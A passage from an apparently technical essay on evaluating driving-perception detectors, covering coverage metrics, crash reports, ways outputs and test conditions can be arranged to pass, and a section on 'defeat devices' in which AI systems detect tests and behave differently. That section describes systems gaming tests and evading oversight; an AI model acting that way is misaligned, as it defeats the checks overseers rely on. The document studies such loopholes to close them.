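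| SparseDrive | NDS | IoU | EC-IoU | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original loss | 52.43 | 43.97 | 42.46 | 0.111 |
| with EC-IoU, exponent 2 | 51.68 | 43.67 | 43.15 | 0.086 |
| with EC-IoU, exponent 4 | 51.46 | 43.51 | 43.25 | 0.078 |

The collision rate fell by 30% while NDS fell by a point, so among these three variants a higher NDS went with more collisions. UniAD, an older end-to-end model, has a lower NDS (49.80%) than any of them and a far higher collision rate (0.610%). A higher NDS therefore went with fewer collisions for the large difference between two models, but with more collisions for small differences between versions of one model, the kind a developer weighs when deciding whether to release an update.

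The test uses the nuScenes dataset, which consists of 20-second recordings of a human driving. At each moment, the model plans a path for the next few seconds, but no car drives that path, simulated or real. Instead, the tester moves an outline of the ego vehicle along the path and checks whether it overlaps the recorded box of another road user at the same time. This is an open-loop test, in which the trajectories of all road users are given in advance, as Hoss and colleagues put it for perception tests.

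When a model is tested on recorded data, its decisions don't change the scene. If it plans to brake a second too late, the next frame was still recorded from the human driver's position, at a safe distance, so its mistakes never build up. The driver behind also doesn't react if the model plans a sudden stop. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that two driving models with the same prediction error on recorded data can differ greatly in how well they drive.

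The collision counts are also tiny. The validation recordings contain about 6,000 annotated frames. If each frame counts once, 0.111% is about seven planned collisions per training run and 0.078% is about five, or roughly 67 against 47 over ten runs. Even if all of these collisions were independent, the difference would be slightly under two standard errors. They surely aren't independent, because the same difficult frames come up in every run. The steady fall from one row to the next is encouraging, but a closed-loop test of the same three variants would be much more convincing.

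### What crash reports reveal about boxes

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which Cruise filed, the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software predicted that the rear section would follow the front one as if the front were still moving forward, so the car started braking too late. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems two days after the crash.

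The distance rule might not have prevented this crash, although it seems like the kind of crash such a rule should prevent. According to the filing, the crash resulted from the prediction of the bus's movement, and there is no mention of a misplaced box. If the box for the rear section was in the right place in every frame, the detector met the requirement until the impact. The rule also doesn't require coverage of parts that the car can't see, and the error concerned such a part.

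A tester could have caught the problem by applying the same rule to the forecast. Suppose the bus was moving at 8 m/s and braked at 2 m/s². After two seconds it would have travelled 12 m, but a forecast that assumed constant speed would put it at 16 m. The forecast would overestimate the distance by 4 m and clearly fail the rule, even though every detected box passed.

The more recent cases are no better as evidence about boxes. In May 2026, US regulators opened an investigation into Avride, whose cars had been in sixteen crashes in Austin and Dallas since December, all with a human monitoring the system. According to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, investigators saw the cars on video moving into occupied lanes, failing to slow down behind other cars and hitting stationary objects. The last two could result from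 an overestimated distance, a missed object or a planner that leaves too little room. The regulators' phrase "inappropriate assertiveness" fits a planning fault at least as well as a detection fault.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that spring after one drove into a flooded road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the cars could detect standing water and slow down but then fail to stop. Water on a road isn't an object with a bounding box, so the requirement doesn't apply. In January, a Waymo car had struck a child. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* relays Waymo's account that the car detected the child at once and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. If that is right, a late or misplaced detection wasn't the cause here either.

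None of these accounts attributes a crash to a box that was too far away or too small. This is only weak evidence that such boxes rarely cause crashes, because companies and regulators describe causes in general terms and don't publish the detector's output. An investigator could check by taking the logged boxes from the last few seconds before each crash, working out the objects' true positions from the full recording, and testing the three conditions in each frame.

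## Detector outputs that pass without being useful or safe

USC and NDS-USC are both lenient towards oversized boxes and underestimated distances. A developer who picks the detector version that scores best on either may therefore end up with boxes that are unsuitable for driving, even without intending to game the score.

### Boxes at the bumper

Liao and colleagues use an accuracy score alongside the rule, and it catches a detector that puts every box at the bumper. Suppose the car occupies the road from 20.0 m to 24.5 m, and the detector gives it a box of the right size from 1.0 m to 5.5 m. The box hides the car completely and is near enough at every point, so it would have a USC of 1 if a tester compared the two. But their centres are 19 m apart, and the nuScenes thresholds, which Deniz and Koçyiğit still used in 2026, go no higher than 4 m. The tester therefore records a miss and a ghost.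 A detector that did this to every object would have an NDS of 0, and mAUSC would have no matched boxes to average.

Two milder versions still pass the matching step. A detector that is otherwise perfect but places every object 1 m too near has an NDS-USC of 0.83. The score is the same at 1.9 m too near, because the boxes match at the same two thresholds and the translation term is already zero at 1 m.

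A detector can also pass without being useful if it adds boxes instead of moving them. Suppose a perfect detector also outputs one box at the bumper in every frame, with lower confidence than any of its real detections. Average precision stays the same because recall reaches 1 before the extra boxes appear in the confidence ranking. mAUSC doesn't count them because they match no real object. NDS-USC stays at 1, but whether the car can move at all depends on the planner's confidence cut-off. To catch this, the tester has to count false boxes at the cut-off the car will use.

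### A box stretched along the road

Matching by centres is a weaker check, because a box can grow in both directions without moving its centre. For example, a box for the same car that runs from 1.0 m to 43.5 m is 42.5 m long, but its centre is at 22.25 m, the same as the car's.

The translation error is 0, so the box matches at all four thresholds. USC is 1. The heading, speed and attributes can all be right. Only the nuScenes scale error reflects the problem:

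$$1 - \frac{4.5}{42.5} \approx 0.89.$$

This error makes up a tenth of NDS and therefore a twentieth of NDS-USC, so it can lower NDS-USC by at most 0.05, however long the boxes are. A detector that did this to every object and was otherwise perfect would have an NDS-USC of about 0.96. The detector that places everything 1 m too near would be far more useful, but its NDS-USC is 0.83.

A real detector could gain from this too. Take PGD after the EC-IoU training by Liao and colleagues, with an NDS of 48.9% and an NDS-USC of 65.3%. If the software enlarged every matched box until it scored 1, NDS would lose at most 10 points and mAUSC would rise to 1:

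$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.389 + 1) \approx 0.694.$$

That change adds about 4 points but makes the detector useless. EC-IoU training had improved PGD by just over 1 point.

The stretched box fails most of the alternative measures. Its IoU of 0.11 is below KITTI's threshold for cars but just above the one TUMTraf originally used. It fails the planning-aware score P-AP because its corners are misplaced by 19 m.

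A minimum EC-IoU can also limit box size. If a tester required an EC-IoU of at least 0.5 as well as coverage, the longest centred box allowed for this car would be about 9 m long and begin at 17.7 m. But an overlap limit is strict for small objects. For a pedestrian half a metre across, a box of the right size would fail if it were about 17 cm too near. For small objects, it makes more sense to limit how many metres in front of the object a box may begin.

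### Leaving out the difficult objects

mAUSC is an average over matched boxes, so a detector can raise it by not reporting the objects it locates badly.

Suppose a detector finds all ten pedestrians. Eight boxes have a USC of 0.95. The other two are a quarter of a metre off to one side, which leaves half of each pedestrian uncovered and gives a USC of 0.50. The average USC is 0.86. If the detector drops those two boxes, the average rises to 0.95, which adds 0.045 to NDS-USC.

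Missing the two pedestrians lowers recall from 1 to 0.8 and average precision in the nuScenes version from 1 to 0.78. mAP has a quarter of the weight in NDS-USC, so the loss from mAP alone is about 0.056. The overall score drops by only 0.01, which is a very small penalty for missing two pedestrians.

With other errors, dropping objects raises NDS-USC. Suppose instead that the ten objects are cars, and that the two bad boxes are for cars 6 m away that the detector places 1.5 m too far away. Their USC is again about 0.5. These boxes already failed to match at the 0.5 m and 1 m thresholds, so dropping them lowers mAP only half as much, and NDS-USC rises by nearly 0.02.

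If mAUSC uses the 2 m matching of the nuScenes error measures, making a bad box worse can have the same effect as dropping it. Suppose the two cars are 10 m away and the detector places them 1.9 m too far, which gives each a USC of 0.59.

| Two cars at 10 m | mAUSC | mAP | Change in NDS-USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 m too far | 0.88 | baseline | – |
| 2.1 m too far | 0.95 | 0.056 lower | about +0.02 |

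The detector got worse at locating two nearby cars and its safety score went up. (Both car examples assume that the bad boxes have the lowest confidence, and they leave out the translation error, which would also improve.)

A detector has no access to the scores its boxes will receive, but uncertainty estimates like PGD's provide a basis for guessing which boxes will score badly. A developer who discards the most uncertain boxes to clean up the output will tend to discard the ones that USC would have penalized.

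Philion and colleagues tested how their planner-based score and NDS respond to misses by deleting each detection with a fixed probability. Both scores got worse as this probability increased, so both penalize random misses. But random deletion removes good and bad boxes alike, so the test can't reveal this problem.

The simplest remedy is to average USC over all real objects, scoring each missed object as 0. Dropping the two pedestrians would then lower the average from 0.86 to 0.76, and pushing the two cars out of matching range would lower the cars' average from 0.88 to 0.76. A tester can also report recall separately for objects that are hard to see. This is possible with the nuScenes data because, as Deniz and Koçyiğit note, each object has a visibility level that records how much of it is visible to the cameras.

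### Boxes that close the gaps

Enlarging every box to achieve coverage can make a narrow street appear blocked without lowering USC. Suppose two cars, each 2 m wide, are parked on opposite sides of a street with 3.5 m between them. The ego vehicle is 1.9 m wide and keeps 0.5 m clear on each side, so it needs 2.9 m and can drive through. If the software makes every box 1.5 times as wide, each parked car appears to be 3 m wide and the gap appears to be only 2.5 m. The ego vehicle then stops, although it would have had 0.8 m of clearance on each side.

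Both enlarged boxes have a USC of 1, and their centres haven't moved. Even if the software also makes the boxes 1.5 times as long and as tall, the scale error lowers NDS-USC by only 0.035.

The largest factor that keeps the gap open is

$$k = 1 + \frac{3.5 - 2.9}{2} = 1.3.$$

By the formula for proven enlargement factors, a factor of 1.3 guarantees coverage only if every box has an IoU of at least 0.87 before enlargement. So a developer with a less accurate detector can't both guarantee coverage and have the vehicle drive down this street.

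### Measuring the cost of false braking

None of the scores so far expresses over-caution in terms of what the car does. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert ghosts and misses into the braking they would call for. If the gap to an object is closing at speed $\Delta v$, the object's centre is at distance $R$ and the car reacts after $t_r = 0.3$ s, the constant deceleration needed to avoid it is

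$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}.$$

At 8 m/s with a stationary ghost 25 m ahead, that is 1.4 m/s².

For ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there, False Speed Reduction (FSR) is the average deceleration needed multiplied by the time the ghost lasts. For misses, the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest deceleration needed at any moment, allowing for the object's own acceleration. An FSR above 5 m/s or an MDR above 6 m/s² counts as "imminent", the most severe of four levels.

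In one nuScenes scene, a ghost detection stayed 20 to 25 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Responding to it never required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but the FSR was 7.2 m/s. The car was travelling at about 8 m/s, so a planner that relied on the detector would have nearly stopped for an object that wasn't there. In an Argoverse 2 recording, BEVFusion missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, and the MDR was 2.4 m/s².

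That miss is only "moderate" on their scale because the recorded car slowed down anyway and both vehicles stopped. A car that relied on the detector wouldn't have known there was anything to brake for. MDR measures how hard the car would have to brake if it noticed the object. This is useful for sorting misses, but it doesn't measure how severe a crash a miss could cause.

FSR can overstate how much speed a car would lose by braking for a ghost. The largest value in the nuScenes results is 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. One reason is that the recorded car never brakes for the ghost, so the formula counts the same braking again in every frame. Another is that the formula multiplies the average braking by the ghost's full duration, but averages over only the frames that require braking. A ghost that lasts 10 seconds and requires braking at 2 m/s² during just one of them gets an FSR of 20 m/s, although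 the car would lose only 2 m/s.

As a way of comparing detectors, the measures are more convincing. These are the nuScenes results for cars, with each object or ghost counted once for as long as it lasts:

| System | Ghosts | Total FSR (m/s) | Missed cars | Total MDR (m/s²) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii with AB3DMOT (lidar) | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 | 0.70 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 | 0.67 |
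| BEVFusion (lidar and camera) | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 | 0.60 |

CenterPoint has more ghosts than the first system, but they cause a third less braking in total. BEVFusion causes far less unnecessary braking than either but misses the most cars. Part of that contrast comes from the test, because Kaul and colleagues used a confidence cut-off of 0.1 for all three, which is stricter for some detectors than for others. The two lidar systems also switched order on total FSR when tested on Argoverse 2.

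The totals greatly overestimate real braking because Kaul and colleagues count any object that could possibly reach the autonomous vehicle's position within 5 seconds, regardless of lane. About 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR were outside the autonomous vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. A stricter check, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, cut the number of scored ghosts from 107,937 to 1,465. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find cases worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

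### What the effort measures don't catch

FSR and MDR apply only to unmatched boxes and objects. The stretched box matches its car perfectly, so its FSR is zero. Scoring matched boxes with the same formula wouldn't help by itself, because $R$ is the distance to the centre, which stretching doesn't change.

A tester could instead measure the distance to the nearest surface and compare the braking required for the predicted object with that required for the real one. The next table gives an example for the car at 20 m, which is stationary while the ego vehicle approaches at 8 m/s. Kaul and colleagues cap the braking at 10 m/s².

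| Box | Begins at | Braking needed (m/s²) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 20.0 m | 1.82 | – |
| A, 1 m too near | 19.0 m | 1.93 | +0.11 |
| B, 1 m too far | 21.0 m | 1.72 | −0.10 |
| 1.5 times as long | 18.9 m | 1.94 | +0.12 |
| stretched | 1.0 m | 10 (cap) | +8.2 |

A positive difference means unnecessary braking, and a negative one means braking that the planner would omit. The stretched box is immediately noticeable. The box that is 50% longer does little harm, because nearly all the harm from moderate enlargement comes from enlargement at the sides.

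Kaul and colleagues also have a sideways measure, Lateral Evasion Acceleration, which is the smallest sideways acceleration that would get the car past an object with half a metre to spare. It treats each object separately. In the street with the two parked cars, the ego vehicle would have to move over by 0.2 m to pass either enlarged box with that margin. If it has 2 seconds, that takes only 0.1 m/s², well inside the "safe" range. But it would have to move left for one box and right for the other, so a tester can find the closed gap only by looking at all the boxes together.

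### Unexpected braking on real roads

Unnecessary braking has contributed to injuries. The US regulator NHTSA began investigating Zoox in 2024 after its automated vehicles braked suddenly and were hit from behind. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), hard braking by the fleet of 258 vehicles contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled the software, stating that it may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA closed the case in March 2025 after an update resolved the problem.

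Owners of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y complained that their cars braked for no reason while the driver-assistance system was on, typically losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that the investigation covered 695,000 cars and identified no collisions. The agency closed the case in June 2026 without requiring any action, but noted that this didn't mean it had found that no defect exists. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021.

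A loss of 10 to 20 mph is 4.5 to 8.9 m/s, so most of that range is "imminent" on Kaul and colleagues' scale. Even 4.5 m/s exceeds the limit of about 3.5 m/s that they cite as Euro NCAP's criterion for false emergency braking. So a high FSR doesn't mean that a crash is likely. The Tesla drivers could also end the braking by pressing the accelerator, and typically did, but a car without a driver lacks this safeguard.

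NHTSA received 1,294 complaints that emergency braking had activated inadvertently in Honda CR-V and Accord cars, and counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. In an investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport for braking with no apparent obstruction ahead, NHTSA lists three crashes with eight people injured. These reports are mostly owners' allegations.

People inside the car can get hurt without a collision. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* relays TechCrunch's findings from US workplace-safety data. An employer of Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking, and one driver was off work for more than 150 days. Zoox drivers described abrupt stops, some for road debris that didn't exist.

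The non-existent debris seems to have been a ghost detection. Otherwise, we can't tell from these accounts whether the detector, the prediction or the planner was at fault, and none of them mentions an oversized box. But they show that "nearer is safer" stops being true once a box is near enough to trigger hard braking.

Whether unnecessary braking causes a collision can depend on how hard the car brakes. For example, two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 6 m/s². If the front car brakes unnecessarily at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks from 15 m to about 12 m and the cars don't collide. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the car behind hits it with a speed difference of 9 m/s.

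FSR can give the less dangerous of two ghosts a higher score. In one scene that Kaul and colleagues analyse, a ghost that would cause mild braking of 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while one that would cause braking of 6.4 m/s² for a second and a half scored 9.5 m/s. The first would waste more of the passengers' time, but the second is more likely to cause a rear-end collision. A limit on unnecessary braking therefore needs a maximum for the deceleration as well as for the total speed reduction.

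A detector that consistently places objects a metre or so too close is fairly harmless, since the planner just brakes slightly earlier. A box that suddenly grows or jumps towards the car is more dangerous, but USC doesn't penalize this as long as the box still covers the object.

### Limits that would close the loopholes

Three additions would block most of these outputs. The first is a size limit on how far a box may extend beyond its object. The second is a free-space test, in which the tester marks the stretches of road and the gaps that the ego vehicle could use, then checks that the boxes leave them open at the planner's confidence cut-off. The third is a recall rule that gives missed objects a USC of 0.

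| Detector output | Size limit | Free-space test | Missed objects count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| every box moved to the bumper | no | blocks it | blocks it |
| extra low-confidence boxes at the bumper | no | blocks it if the planner would use them | no |
| box stretched along the road | blocks it | blocks it | no |
| difficult objects left out | no | no | blocks it |
| bad boxes pushed out of matching range | no | no | blocks it |
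| every box enlarged by half | only if the limit is tight | blocks it where gaps are narrow | no |

No single test is enough. The free-space test catches the most forms of over-caution, but a detector that reports nothing would get a perfect score on it. Each test also needs its own pass mark, because in an average such as NDS-USC, perfect coverage can make up for a blocked road, which is how the stretched boxes scored 0.96.

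The additions restore an accuracy requirement that the coverage rule had relaxed. In the street with the parked cars, the side of each box must now lie 0 to 0.3 m outside the real car, so a detector that aims for the middle of that range can be off by at most 0.15 m either way.

The same happens with distance. Suppose a camera detector's distance errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m. Under the coverage rule alone, the developer can move every box 2.3 m nearer, and 99% of them will then satisfy the distance condition. If each box must also begin no more than 1 m in front of its object, the developer's best option is to aim for half a metre in front, and only 38% of the boxes will pass. A lidar detector with a standard deviation of 0.1 m would pass practically every time. For 99% of the camera's boxes to pass, the tester would have to let them begin up to 5.2 m in front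 of the object, which is more than the length of the car.

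## Test conditions that can be arranged to produce a pass

Even with a size limit, a free-space test and a rule for missed objects, someone still has to choose the recordings, labels and thresholds, and these choices can change a result as much as a better detector would. Hoss compiled a checklist of them and applied it to nuScenes and to one of Hoss's own earlier tests, in which a hovering drone supplied the reference positions. The original publication of the drone test omitted several details on the checklist, apparently only because nobody had thought to include them.

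### Which objects count

A 1 m overestimate of distance lowers USC less for objects that are farther away. For a car straight ahead, the score is 0.75 at 10 m, 0.86 at 20 m and 0.93 at 40 m. A detector that always makes this error averages 0.81 on equal numbers of cars at 10 m and 20 m. If the tester adds cars at 40 m, so that there are equal numbers at 10 m, 20 m and 40 m, the average rises to 0.85.

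Real errors tend to grow with distance, but when Liao and colleagues (2024) moved from objects within 10 m to objects between 10 and 20 m away, mAP and NDS tended to fall while mAUSC rose. A developer who wanted the best scores would therefore report mAP at short range and mAUSC at longer range.

Whether a test should include hidden objects depends on the planner. In one of Hoss's examples, a truck hides a cyclist from the car but not from the drone. If the planner is already designed to allow for somebody behind every truck, the detector doesn't need to find the cyclist. Otherwise, leaving the cyclist out of the test removes a real danger from the result. A company that supplies only the detector may not know which planner its customer will use.

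A tester can also raise recall by excluding objects with few sensor returns. nuScenes counts an object if it returned at least one lidar or radar point. Suppose a tester raises the minimum to five. Of 100 pedestrians, 80 have five points or more, and the detector finds 76 of them. The other 20 have fewer points, and it finds 8. The new minimum raises recall from 84% to 95%, but the excluded pedestrians are just as vulnerable in a collision.

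The rule is also somewhat circular, because the points in nuScenes come from the same set of sensors that the detectors use. If a carmaker applied the rule with its own test car, a weaker lidar would return fewer points, so the rule would exclude more pedestrians and make the test easier.

A developer can raise a detector's mAP by leaving out a class that it detects poorly. PointPillars had an average precision of only 1.1% for bicycles in the 2019 nuScenes comparison, and leaving out that class would raise its mAP from 0.305 to 0.338. This can look routine, because leaving out a class that has no objects in range corrects an unfair zero. The developer could also defend leaving out bicycles by pointing out that they are rare in the data.

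Testers may also leave out whole areas, such as ground more than 20 m from any road. Hoss warns that a pedestrian in such an area might be running towards the intersection.

### What the labels mark, and who draws them

A label can mark the whole object or only the part that the sensors picked up. Suppose a parked car hides 0.8 m of a van that is 2 m wide, and the detector draws a box around the visible 1.2 m. The box covers 100% of a label for the visible part but 60% of a label for the whole van.

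The choice can also penalize a correct box. If the label for a 12 m truck marks only the 1 m visible from behind, the label's centre is 5.5 m from the centre of a correct full-length box, so the two do not match even under the loosest nuScenes threshold.

Labels for whole objects involve guesswork. According to Hoss, annotators following the nuScenes instructions use their "best judgment" on the box when they are "reasonably sure" of an object's shape and location. The dataset's creators describe several validation steps but have published no figures on label accuracy.

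The coverage rule assumes perfect labels and has no tolerance, so even small labeling errors matter a lot. If the detector is flawless and the annotators' errors are small and random, about half of the labels will put the object's near face slightly too close, and about half of the detector's perfect boxes will therefore count as too far away. If the annotators' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a tolerance of 20 cm would let about 98% of the perfect boxes pass. But somebody has to choose that tolerance, and it would also let through boxes that really are 20 cm too far away.

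More elaborate reference systems have errors too. In Hoss's drone test, aligning the drone's coordinates with the car's introduced an error of roughly 0.1 m, and synchronizing the two recordings added another 0.14 m on average.

A steady bias is worse than random error because it doesn't average out. To save time, a company may let its own detector draw the first version of each label and ask annotators to correct it. If the detector places dark trucks 0.5 m too far away and the annotators correct only 0.1 m of that, the labels will still be off by 0.4 m. The test will then measure the detector's error as 0.1 m instead of 0.5 m. Topan, Anand and colleagues say in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* that developers must measure the errors of any labelling tool and allow for them in the safety argument, because a systematic fault in the labels can bias the final result.

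### Thresholds, timing and averages

In 2024, Liao and colleagues tightened one matching threshold from 2 m to 1 m for objects within 10 m. This can raise mAUSC without any change to the detector, because badly placed boxes no longer match and drop out of the average. For example, if three of ten cars are 8 m away and placed 1.5 m too far, and the other seven are placed perfectly, the average rises from 0.88 to 1. The change doesn't lower mAP if mAP keeps its own four thresholds, as in nuScenes.

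Timing choices are easier to overlook. nuScenes evaluates two frames per second, so an error that lasts 0.3 seconds has a 40% chance of falling entirely between evaluated frames. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 4.5 m in those 0.3 seconds.

nuScenes also compares each box with the object's position when the sensors recorded it, however long the detector then takes. Suppose the detector needs 0.2 seconds and the car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s. A box that was perfect at the time of recording is 3 m too far away when the planner receives it. The software can correct for the car's own motion, but if the object is an oncoming car at the same speed, it has come another 3 m closer. Depending on which moment the tester uses, the same box passes or fails.

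Averaging can then hide any remaining failures. Suppose a detector has a USC of 0.95 on every box in a test of 30,000, except that it leaves one pedestrian mostly uncovered for three seconds. At 10 frames per second, that is 30 boxes with a score of, say, 0.3, which lowers the average from 0.950 to 0.949. A truck that the car follows for a minute supplies 600 boxes, so it counts twenty times as much as the pedestrian. Reporting the score for each object's worst second would show the failure.

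Topan and colleagues also warn about failures that mainly affect one group. They borrow an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman of a vehicle that would pass a test based on its average performance because it is safer than human drivers overall, even though its accidents mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

### Five minutes without a failure

A test without any failures looks convincing, but how much it establishes depends on its length. If each frame fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ frames is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

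$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 clean frames, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At 10 frames per second, that is five minutes of driving, and a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 36 bad frames an hour.

Even that limit is too low because, as with calibration data, neighbouring frames aren't independent. If errors typically last five seconds, the five minutes contain only about 60 separate chances to fail. The limit is then about 5% of five-second stretches, so there could be as many as 35 failures an hour.

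The nuScenes validation data are not much better for this purpose. They are sufficient to rank detectors but far too limited to certify one, since they contain about 6,000 frames at two per second, or 50 minutes, split into 150 recordings of 20 seconds. A detector that met the coverage rule in all 150 could still fail in 2% of 20-second stretches, or three to four times an hour.

Topan and colleagues give an illustrative target for a driverless car of one camera error "relevant to lane changes" in 10,000 hours. By the same arithmetic, the developer needs about 30,000 hours without such an error to show that the car meets this target. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day could record that in about five weeks. One error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 hours. Topan and colleagues also mention targets of one death in 10 million to 100 million hours. The same hundred cars would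 need about a century to show that they meet even the 10-million-hour target.

Engineers need to define "relevant" before the driving starts. If they decide afterwards whether an error in a van's detected position was relevant to a lane change, they can always reach 30,000 hours without an error by ruling errors irrelevant.

Labeling is also an obstacle, because 30,000 hours at 10 frames per second contain more than a billion frames, too many to label by hand. A developer who collects enough data for sound statistics must therefore rely on automatic labels, with the risk of bias described above. Labeling only the recordings that involve lane changes reduces the work considerably, but the tool that selects them must not miss the ones where the detector failed.

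### Trying until it passes

A detector whose failure rate is exactly at the 95% limit still has a 5% chance of a clean test. If the developer runs 14 such tests on fresh recordings, the chance that at least one is clean is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or about 51%. The developer could then report only the clean test and claim 95% confidence without giving a false number.

Engineers may repeat a test in good faith. In ordinary development, they find a failure, retrain the detector and test again. But if they reuse the same recordings, the test statistics are no longer valid, because the detector gradually adapts to the particular trucks and junctions in those recordings.

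Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions has a similar effect without any retraining. If a developer has 20 equally good versions and chance moves each one's score on the test data by about half a point, the highest score will be about 0.9 points above their true level. For comparison, the EC-IoU loss raised the NDS-USC of the camera detectors PGD and PETR by 1.2 and 0.7 points. Liao and colleagues averaged three runs for each of those figures instead of reporting the best one, so this effect doesn't explain the gains.

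The formula for the score can vary too. In 2022, Liao and colleagues cited surveys that found more than ten ways of computing average precision, and warned that evaluators could tune the settings to get better scores.

### When is changing the protocol honest?

Liao and colleagues changed established protocols in both of their main studies. Besides tightening the nearby threshold in 2024, they shortened the range from 50 m to 20 m and left out empty classes. In 2026, they rescored TUMTraf from the car's viewpoint, first with IoU and then with EC-IoU. The original roadside scores show how far this moved the results for the lidar detectors:

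| mAP (%) | Roadside view | Ego view, IoU | Ego view, EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle lidar only | 25.12 | 56.98 | 55.09 |
| With roadside lidar | 38.53 | 67.49 | 55.76 |
| Gain from roadside lidar | 13.41 | 10.51 | 0.67 |

The vehicle's score more than doubled without any change to the detector, mainly because the test no longer included objects that only the roadside camera could see. The measured benefit of the roadside lidar ranges from large to almost none, depending on the column.

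This is still an honest choice, because the researchers wanted to know how well the car perceives what is relevant to it, which calls for the ego view. They explained each change, applied it to every detector and printed the old scores next to the new ones, so a reader who prefers the roadside view can use it. The changes also didn't consistently favour one side, since the last one removed most of the advantage of the cooperative system the researchers were studying.

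A manipulated test may use exactly the same adjustments as a legitimate one, but differs in when and why the tester made them. For example, a tester might see the detector fail at 40 m, then shorten the range to get a pass and report only the shorter range. An outsider usually can't tell from the final report, because "we focused on nearby objects for safety reasons" is a good justification whether the tester chose the range before or after seeing the failure.

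### Detectors that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the detector works the same way in the test as on the road. Volkswagen's diesel cars worked differently in emissions tests. Their software detected when a car was on a dynamometer, the set of rollers used for the tests, and adjusted the engine to pollute less until the test ended. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and the US Environmental Protection Agency took action in 2015.

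Emissions law calls such a component a defeat device. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) extends the term to AI and sets three conditions: some property of the input distinguishes the test from normal use, the system behaves differently depending on that property without its operators having declared this, and it does better on the test's stated criterion during the test than in use. A detector that only gets worse in fog doesn't qualify, because it has no hidden mechanism for switching how it behaves.

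The definition doesn't require anyone to have intended the deception. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms in which the researchers wanted to prevent fast replication and checked the rate in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. The paper also lists deliberate cases from consumer products, including smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks and HP printers that accepted other makers' ink during testing but rejected it months later.

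Neither paper includes a worked example from driving perception, and there seems to be no public case of a driving detector that detected a test and changed its behaviour. This is only mildly reassuring, because Ferrara searched the literature on machine-learning safety, language bias and AI governance, which is not where a driving case would most likely appear, and outsiders can rarely compare how a carmaker's detector behaves in testing and in traffic.

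More plausibly, a developer might train a detector on thousands of images of the standard dummy used in braking tests. Even if nobody wrote a switch into it, the detector might then find the dummy every time and real pedestrians less often. Ferrara counts a model trained on its own benchmark as a defeat device, but not one that merely performs poorly on unfamiliar inputs. This detector would be near the boundary. Whether or not it counts as a defeat device, the braking test would overstate how well the car detects people.

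Kovařík and colleagues show that passing tests is much weaker evidence of safety if a bad system can tell a test from normal use. Suppose there is an even chance that a system is bad, and a bad system fails 1% of the time, both in tests and in use. If the system passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is bad falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a bad system can tell a test from normal use, it would also pass all 1,000. The chance that the system is bad would then still be even, and another 1,000 tests wouldn't change that.

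### What regulators and standards require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. Because the countries belong to two different treaties, the rules come in two versions, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) and UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The United States, Canada and China voted for the Global Technical Regulation, which doesn't oblige countries to accept each other's approvals.

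A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly one month from adoption, which seems too short for Regulation No. 185 because the treaty lets countries object first. In early December 2026, carmakers are therefore probably still waiting for the regulation to take effect.

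The rules concern the manufacturer and the whole vehicle. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, credible test environments, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It must also monitor the vehicles in service and equip them to record safety-relevant data. WAM reports that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. None of these accounts mentions a limit on how much of an object a bounding box may leave uncovered or how far behind the object the box may lie. Such a limit would fit poorly with rules that leave manufacturers to argue for themselves that their vehicles are safe.

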